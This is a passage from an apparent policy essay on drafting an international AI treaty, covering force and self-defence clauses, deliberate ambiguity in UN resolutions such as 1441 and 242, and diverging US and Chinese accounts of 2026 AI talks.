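Treaty law lets parties agree that some obligations survive withdrawal, which gives Article XV a possible basis. But permanent consent to attack is harder to defend than temporary consent. David Wippman, an American scholar, thought Panama could not revoke the canal treaties partly because the power they gave the United States was limited in scope and duration. Article XV has no time limit, so a government could be exposed to attack because of a treaty its predecessors left decades earlier.

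### Wording that reserves, excludes or limits action alone

The simplest choice is to reserve whatever rights the parties already have:

> Nothing in this Agreement affects a Party's right of self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter of the United Nations. This Agreement does not give any Party a right to use force.

The second sentence matters most because, without it, a government could cite the agreement's warnings about extinction as evidence that the parties had accepted a wider right of self-defence. The wording leaves the dispute over pre-emptive self-defence unresolved, which may be the most that negotiators can agree on.

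Parties that wanted a firm exclusion could write:

> No Party shall use force or carry out sabotage against another Party in response to a suspected breach of this Agreement, unless the Security Council has authorised it. A training run is not in itself an armed attack.

This suits an agreement between nuclear powers, whose threats to bomb each other's data centres would be empty or extremely dangerous. It makes enforcement depend on sanctions, chip controls and the other parties' resolve. Governments that share MIRI's view of superintelligence would probably find that too weak.

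A middle course permits force in narrow circumstances and takes the judgement away from the state that wants to use it. This version assumes an enlarged Executive Council:

1. Neither a breach of this Agreement nor the Executive Council's failure to adopt a decision entitles a Party to use force or carry out sabotage. No earlier resolution or agreement authorises force to enforce this Agreement.
2. If the Executive Council has determined that a Party has committed a serious breach and lesser measures have failed, it may authorise named Parties to disable a named cluster. This requires a three-quarters vote. The authorisation lapses after 30 days. Each Party consents in advance to measures under this paragraph.
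3. The Party concerned, any Party that reported the matter and any Party that would carry out the measure shall not vote under paragraph 2.
4. The Executive Council may not authorise force against a State that is not a Party. It may ask the Security Council to do so, and its request shall name the target, the purpose and an end date.
5. A Party that claims to act in self-defence shall immediately report to the Security Council, and shall give the Technical Body its evidence within 24 hours. It must show that the danger was imminent and that no measure under this Agreement could have averted it in time.
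6. The Executive Council shall decide within seven days whether the Party has met the conditions in paragraph 5. Neither the acting Party nor the Party it has attacked shall vote. If the Executive Council does not approve the action within that time, the Party shall end it.
7. In place of the remedies in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a Party may respond to a determined breach by suspending chip sales and other benefits to the Party responsible. It may not suspend the limits on training.
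8. The consent in paragraph 2 continues for two years after a Party's withdrawal takes effect, and then ends.

Under paragraph 1, a deadlock would give no member a right it did not already have, which addresses Negroponte's 2002 statement. Paragraph 6 puts the burden of a deadlock on the state that attacked. Paragraph 2 is the most open to legal challenge because it relies on Koplow's argument about consent. Drafters who reject that argument can delete paragraphs 2, 3 and 8 and leave any authorisation of force to the Security Council.

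## Choosing between clear and ambiguous wording

Clear wording is useful only if negotiators will accept it. In 2002 the United States refused a sentence requiring a second Council decision before war, while France, Russia and China refused one authorising war. The Council adopted a text with neither. Byers argues that its members left the text ambiguous deliberately and had good reasons to do so.

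### Agreeing to disagree

Byers calls this intentional ambiguity, meaning wording that negotiators knowingly leave open to conflicting readings so that all of them can accept it. Negotiators had used it before. After Israeli commandos freed hostages at Entebbe airport in Uganda in 1976, governments negotiated the 1979 convention against hostage-taking. Developing countries feared that stronger states would use rescues as a pretext for intervention, and the convention neither grants nor denies a right to rescue hostages. In 1975 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on Korea on the same day. One called the armistice indispensable to peace, and the other said that a durable peace could not be expected while the armistice stayed as it was.

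Byers infers mainly from the result that the ambiguity in Resolution 1441 was deliberate. Governments that were working hard to obtain or prevent an authorisation bargained for eight weeks over five pages, and left both readings open. He also cites reports of what France did later. According to the *Financial Times*, Jean-David Levitte, who had moved from the UN to become France's ambassador in Washington, met the deputy national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, in late February 2003 and urged him to drop the second resolution. Levitte reportedly warned that the legality would be "hazy" if the United States went to war without another vote, but that nobody would doubt the war was illegal if it sought a vote and failed. James Rubin, a former State Department spokesman, reported that Levitte told Vice President Dick Cheney that the two countries should "agree to disagree". Through other channels,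 French diplomats advised the Americans to rely on their own interpretation.

These are press accounts of private conversations, and by February France had a reason to avoid a showdown regardless of what it had understood in November. But the Iraq Inquiry, which had access to the British government's papers, also found that the ambiguities were deliberate. Jeremy Greenstock told the inquiry that the American and French positions had been "irreconcilable" and that diplomacy had been "too clever for its own good".

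Most governments gained something from the compromise. Tony Blair could offer a sceptical public a legal argument for war. President Bush kept Britain's support and satisfied the many Americans who wanted him to go through the UN. France and Russia, to which Iraq owed large debts, postponed the war and kept their legal objection to it. Syria avoided offending the United States without endorsing an invasion.

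Byers also thinks the ambiguity protected the general law on the use of force. In 2002 Bush had claimed a right to attack threats before they became imminent. If he had invaded Iraq on that ground alone and most other governments had supported him, they could have changed customary international law, the unwritten rules based on what states do and accept as lawful. Resolution 1441 gave Washington and London a narrower argument about one country's disarmament. Byers calls this "legal damage control" in a dispute that was going to be decided by power anyway.

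Events partly support his view. Both governments justified the invasion to the Council by citing its resolutions on Iraq, which no government could use to justify invading another country. But the same argument weakened trust in the Council's resolutions, and every later authorisation of force depends on that trust. It is also uncertain how much damage the ambiguity prevented. Few governments would have supported a war based openly on pre-emption, and condemnation from the others might have strengthened the ban on force.

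Byers (2021), in *Still agreeing to disagree*, extended the argument to resolutions on Libya and Syria. He identified five forms of "constructive ambiguity" and argued that this ambiguity is not a "design weakness". Resolution 2249, which the Council adopted in 2015 after Islamic State's attacks in Paris, is an example. The Council called on states to take "all necessary measures" in territory the group held, but did not invoke Chapter VII or say that it was authorising anything. Governments could therefore vote in favour whether or not they thought bombing Syria required the Council's permission.

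### What the ambiguity cost

The best objection to this account is that some members may not have agreed to disagree at all. *Postscript on "The Serious Consequences of Word Games"* (Craig Scott, 2010) collects reports of two late changes that helped win Russia's vote. The sponsors replaced "or" with "and" in paragraph 4, and "restore" with "secure" before "international peace and security" in paragraph 12. American officials told the *New York Times* that these changes persuaded President Vladimir Putin the night before the vote. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Yuri Fedotov, said that if problems arose, Council members would now meet and "decide on further action".

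Paragraph 12 commits the Council only to meet and consider the situation, not to decide on further action. Fedotov may have been presenting a defeat as a success, as a *Guardian* journalist suspected at the time. If he was sincere, Russia voted for the resolution believing it contained a promise that it did not. A week earlier, Jack Straw had told Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, that the issue would have to go back to the Council to decide what action to take. Ivanov said he wanted to avoid "situations of ambiguity", and Straw replied that there was no intention of using force unless it was absolutely essential. The exchange looks more like Russia relying on Britain's assurance than like the two sides agreeing to disagree.

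The ambiguity also surprised people on the winning side. Lord Goldsmith told the Iraq Inquiry that nobody had asked him about the words "for assessment" before the vote, and that he would have called them "problematic" and argued for their removal. They became central to his advice and caused him "much difficulty". Negotiators can intend a compromise without having worked out the effect of each word.

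A week before the vote, Scott, a Canadian law professor, had warned that the United States and Britain might impose their own reading of "serious consequences", which he called "interpretive unilateralism". He urged other members to put on record what the resolution did not permit. Many did so in their explanations of vote, the statements in which states say how they understand a text they are voting on. France, Russia and China also issued a joint declaration that the Council would have to take a position on any reported breach. Scott leaves open whether these statements made a second resolution legally necessary. They did not stop the war, and Greenstock thought that France and Russia had been surprisingly equivocal in their speeches. He attributed this to their failed attempt to get a clear requirement into the text.

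After the invasion, Council members drafted resolutions more carefully. Byers notes that they worded Resolution 1483 of May 2003, on the occupation of Iraq, very tightly so that nobody could easily read it as approving the war retroactively. They took the same care with Resolution 1511 that October, although it authorised an American-led force to provide security. In July 2006, the Council threatened Iran with measures over its nuclear programme but limited them to Article 41, which excludes force. It added that "further decisions will be required", the kind of sentence France and Russia had failed to obtain on Iraq.

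More careful drafting can reflect learning as well as lost trust, but Libya is a clearer example of lost trust. In 2011 the Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect Libyan civilians, and NATO's air campaign helped rebels overthrow the government. Russia and China, which had abstained, complained that NATO had gone far beyond the mandate. Russia cited Libya that October when it vetoed a mild resolution on Syria. Russia had other reasons to protect Syria, its ally, but a government that feels tricked over a resolution has a good excuse to refuse later ones.

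Byers concedes another drawback of ambiguity, which is that the vaguer a rule is, the more power and influence can shape how states apply it. In an AI agreement, the United States and China could usually impose their own readings on smaller members, so the smaller members have the most to gain from precise wording.

### Would clear wording have stopped the war?

Clear wording would probably have stopped the resolution from passing. The Iraq Inquiry records Greenstock's judgement in September 2002 that an explicit authorisation of force was "simply a non-starter" with China, France and Russia. He also described the United States as absolutely determined to resist any requirement for a second decision, and his own instructions were not to concede one.

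Inspectors could still have returned without a new resolution, because Iraq had agreed on 16 September to admit them. They would have worked under weaker rules, with special arrangements for presidential palaces. The United States might not have waited for them. On 31 October David Manning, Blair's foreign policy adviser, pointed out to Condoleezza Rice that the inspection timetable no longer matched a military plan that could begin in early January. He asked whether the campaign could wait until the following winter but got no answer.

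If Washington had instead accepted a second-decision clause to keep its allies, the revival argument would have become very hard to make. But Bush would probably have invaded anyway, because Congress had already authorised him to go to war, alone if necessary, and he could have relied on his doctrine of pre-emption, the legal ground that worries Byers most.

Britain is harder to predict. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blair had assured Bush several times that Britain would act if the Council failed to. Two days before the vote he told Bush that they should imply, "without spelling it out", that a veto would not prevent action. He had also agreed to let the Americans include British ground forces in their planning. Yet the head of the armed forces wanted a definite assurance that war would be lawful before he sent troops, and Goldsmith could give it only because the text was open to argument.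 If the text had expressly required a second decision, he would have had almost no legal basis for approving war without one.

Clear wording might therefore have kept Britain out of the invasion. It probably would not have prevented the invasion itself, since Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said on 11 March 2003 that the United States could find ways to manage without British troops.

Two days after the vote, Daalder and Lindsay (2002) wrote in *U.N.'s Iraq Vote Sets Stage for More Friction* that the resolution only postponed the members' differences. They predicted that if Iraq declared it had no banned weapons, Washington and London would see grounds for war and others would see a reason to continue inspections. Iraq did declare this, and the members split as predicted. Daalder and Lindsay traced the split to a disagreement over whether the threat was Saddam Hussein's government or his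 weapons, and no choice of words could have settled that disagreement.

The ambiguous wording gave inspectors months to work, and it may have put useful pressure on Iraq. Straw argued that leaving force to a second resolution would make war more likely, because Iraq would see that approach as weak. Iraq might have been slower to open its palaces to inspectors if it had known that a Russian or French veto protected it. The inspectors used the time well and found no stockpiles. But no one had the authority to make the United States and Britain wait for more evidence, so the extra time did not prevent the war.

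### When ambiguity is tolerable

Vague wording does little harm if someone can settle its meaning later and the parties can tolerate either reading until then. The World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property contains an ambiguity that Byers considers intentional. The agreement lets governments exclude plants from patents, then requires them to protect plant varieties through patents or another effective system. It also provided for a review after four years, and trade panels can rule on disputes in the meantime. If a government misreads the provision, seed companies may lose some income before the government has to change its law.

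Even there the ambiguity favoured one side. The treaty as a whole aims to strengthen intellectual property rights, which supports the reading that extends those rights to plants. Negotiators who accept vague wording should consider which side the rest of the text will help.

Wording is dangerous when a government can act on its own reading, nobody can reverse the result and no court can hear the case. All three were true of Resolution 1441. An AI agreement could contain vague words at either extreme:

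| Vague wording | What could happen while the parties disagree | Could they put it right later? |
|---|---|---|
| "Regular" talks on AI risks | They meet less often than one side wants | Yes, by meeting more often |
| Notice of "significant" training runs | One side learns of a run late | Partly, if inspectors can still examine the model |
| A pause for "worrisome" behaviour | A company loses computing time | Yes, by compensating it |
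| A training limit that may or may not include fine-tuning | A state finishes a run that others consider forbidden | No, once someone has copied the model |
| Military action on "credible evidence" | People die, and a wider war may start | No |

The training limit belongs near the bottom of the table because a large cluster can finish a forbidden run in a day or two, whereas trade lawyers could argue about plants for years. A court that takes six months to rule can't protect anyone from that kind of mistake unless the parties have agreed which reading applies in the meantime.

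Negotiators leave the dangerous questions vague because they cannot agree on them, but they can still weaken the consequence. If the United States and China cannot define a serious breach, they can agree that an alleged breach leads to inspections rather than the destruction of chips. A vague rule is safer when its consequence is mild, and governments are more likely to accept such a rule than a clear rule that one of them opposes.

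### Ways to contain ambiguity

The simplest tool is an agreed statement, a short text that the parties attach to the treaty to explain how they all read a disputed provision. The statement has to be joint. In the 1972 talks on strategic arms, the United States could not get the Soviet Union to accept a definition of a "heavy" missile, so it announced its own. The Soviet Union later deployed a missile larger than the American definition allowed, and the United States could not show that the deployment broke the agreement.

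The parties can also name an interpreter. An interpreter that needs the consent of both disputants is of little use, however. The Security Council could have interpreted Resolution 1441 itself, but any permanent member could have vetoed the interpretation. It also helps if states can ask the interpreter questions before anyone is accused of a breach. China, for example, might more easily accept an unwelcome ruling on whether fine-tuning counts towards a limit if none of its companies were under investigation.

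Giving the International Court of Justice jurisdiction would be a stronger safeguard, but neither main party is likely to agree. The United States ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and China does not accept it either. A specialised arbitral panel that only interprets the agreement is more realistic, because both countries already argue cases before trade panels.

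A definitions annex works best for technical questions, such as what counts as one training run. Experts may need to revise these definitions often, so the technical body should be able to amend them. It should not be able to amend the definitions of words such as "determination" that establish who has power over whom, because a technical update could then remove a government's right to a vote.

The following text combines these tools:

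1. The terms in Annex C have the meaning given there. The Technical Body may amend the technical definitions. Only the Parties, acting together, may amend the others.
2. A statement by one Party about the meaning of this Agreement has no effect on that meaning unless every other Party accepts it in writing.
3. Any Party may ask the arbitral panel what a provision means, whether or not anyone has alleged a breach. The panel shall answer within 21 days, and its answer binds all Parties.
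4. Until the panel answers, no Party may take a measure that is lawful only on one of the disputed readings and that nobody could reverse. No Party may continue a training run that is lawful only on one of those readings.

In a dispute like the one over Iraq, paragraph 4 would have restrained both sides. The accuser could not have attacked on the basis of a disputed clause, and the accused state could not have finished a disputed run while lawyers argued.

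### Checking both language versions

Translation can create a disagreement over a text's meaning or expose an existing one. In the war of June 1967, Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights. The Security Council then unanimously adopted Resolution 242, which in English called for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French version has "des territoires occupés", which normally means "from *the* occupied territories". A reader of the French would expect Israel to leave all of them, while a reader of the English could argue that it might keep some.

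The difference between the English and French texts of Resolution 242 was deliberate. Byers quotes the French jurist Guy de Lacharrière, who wrote that some delegates would accept only the French text and others only the English, and that Israel had pressed hard for the ambiguity. The resolution gave later negotiators a starting point that both sides could accept, and Egypt recovered all of Sinai under its 1979 peace treaty with Israel. But wording meant to postpone a dispute can also prolong it, and almost sixty years after the vote, governments still disagree about how much of the other territory the resolution covers.

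Translation could have exposed the ambiguity before the vote in 2002. According to the Iraq Inquiry, when the permanent members' ambassadors discussed paragraph 4 just before voting, China's ambassador, Wang Yingfan, said he was not clear what "assessment" meant in Chinese. The English word was no clearer, since it could mean either an exchange of opinions or a formal finding. A translator who needs different words for the two has to ask which one the negotiators want. The sponsors kept the word, and two months later Goldsmith was trying to work out what it meant.

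Under the Vienna Convention, the language versions of a treaty normally have equal authority, and readers look for the meaning that best reconciles them. The parties can choose one version to prevail, but neither the United States nor China would readily accept the other's language. Instead, translators from both sides could translate each important clause into the other language and back before the treaty is signed. They would need to check "safety" this way, because the usual Chinese word, *anquan*, also means "security". If the treaty required the parties to share information about AI safety, readers of the English version might take this to mean test results, while readers of the Chinese version might think it included military secrets.

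### Two accounts of the Shenzhen talks

American and Chinese officials already use different words for the subject of their talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements from September 2026. The White House described a channel for "SI incidents" (short for super intelligence), and the Chinese State Council described one for "AI incidents". CBS News reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use the American term, but the Chinese announcement does not use it.

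The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", but most researchers use the term only for systems far more capable than people. The difference is harmless as long as everyone knows what the administration means. But a later American government could argue that the channel covers only the more capable systems, and that it need not report an accident with an ordinary one. A one-line definition would prevent this.

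The two September texts otherwise matched closely, but the accounts of the November meeting in Shenzhen differ in substance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the promise in two ways in a single television interview carried by AsiaOne. He mentioned a human role in "any military decisions", which would cover a drone choosing a single target, and a human role in launching a "major military operation", which might cover only the order to begin a campaign.

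Xinhua reported a broader call by Xi for human control of civilian AI as well as weapons. It is also weaker, because it is one leader's proposal rather than a commitment by both. Xinhua did report an agreement on an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", so a general habit of omitting agreements does not easily explain why it reported none on military AI. The public record does not show whether the leaders reached an oral understanding that Beijing preferred not to publish or Bessent mistook a general remark for a promise.

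China and the United States adopted the phrase "strategic stability" at their summit in Beijing in May 2026, but they define it differently, as Liu points out in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*. American arms-control specialists traditionally use it to mean that neither side has a reason to launch its nuclear weapons first. Xi applies it to the whole relationship, including trade and Taiwan.

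An earlier American commitment with Xi was more precise. In November 2024, he and President Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The sentence specifies the decision it covers, though it does not define control, and it was in writing from the start.

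*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work. A human could be "involved" by choosing each target, by having a few seconds to cancel an attack, or by approving an operation weeks before it starts. This ambiguity is tolerable for now because no penalty depends on the understanding and the presidents expect to meet again in Miami within weeks. It would become dangerous if a commander relied on the understanding in a crisis, for example by assuming that a Chinese or American missile launch must have been a human choice.

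A clearer sentence might read: "No AI system may attack a target until a human commander has examined that target and ordered the attack." Negotiators would immediately have to decide whether this rule applied to ship and missile defences that fire automatically at incoming weapons, which both countries have and would refuse to give up.
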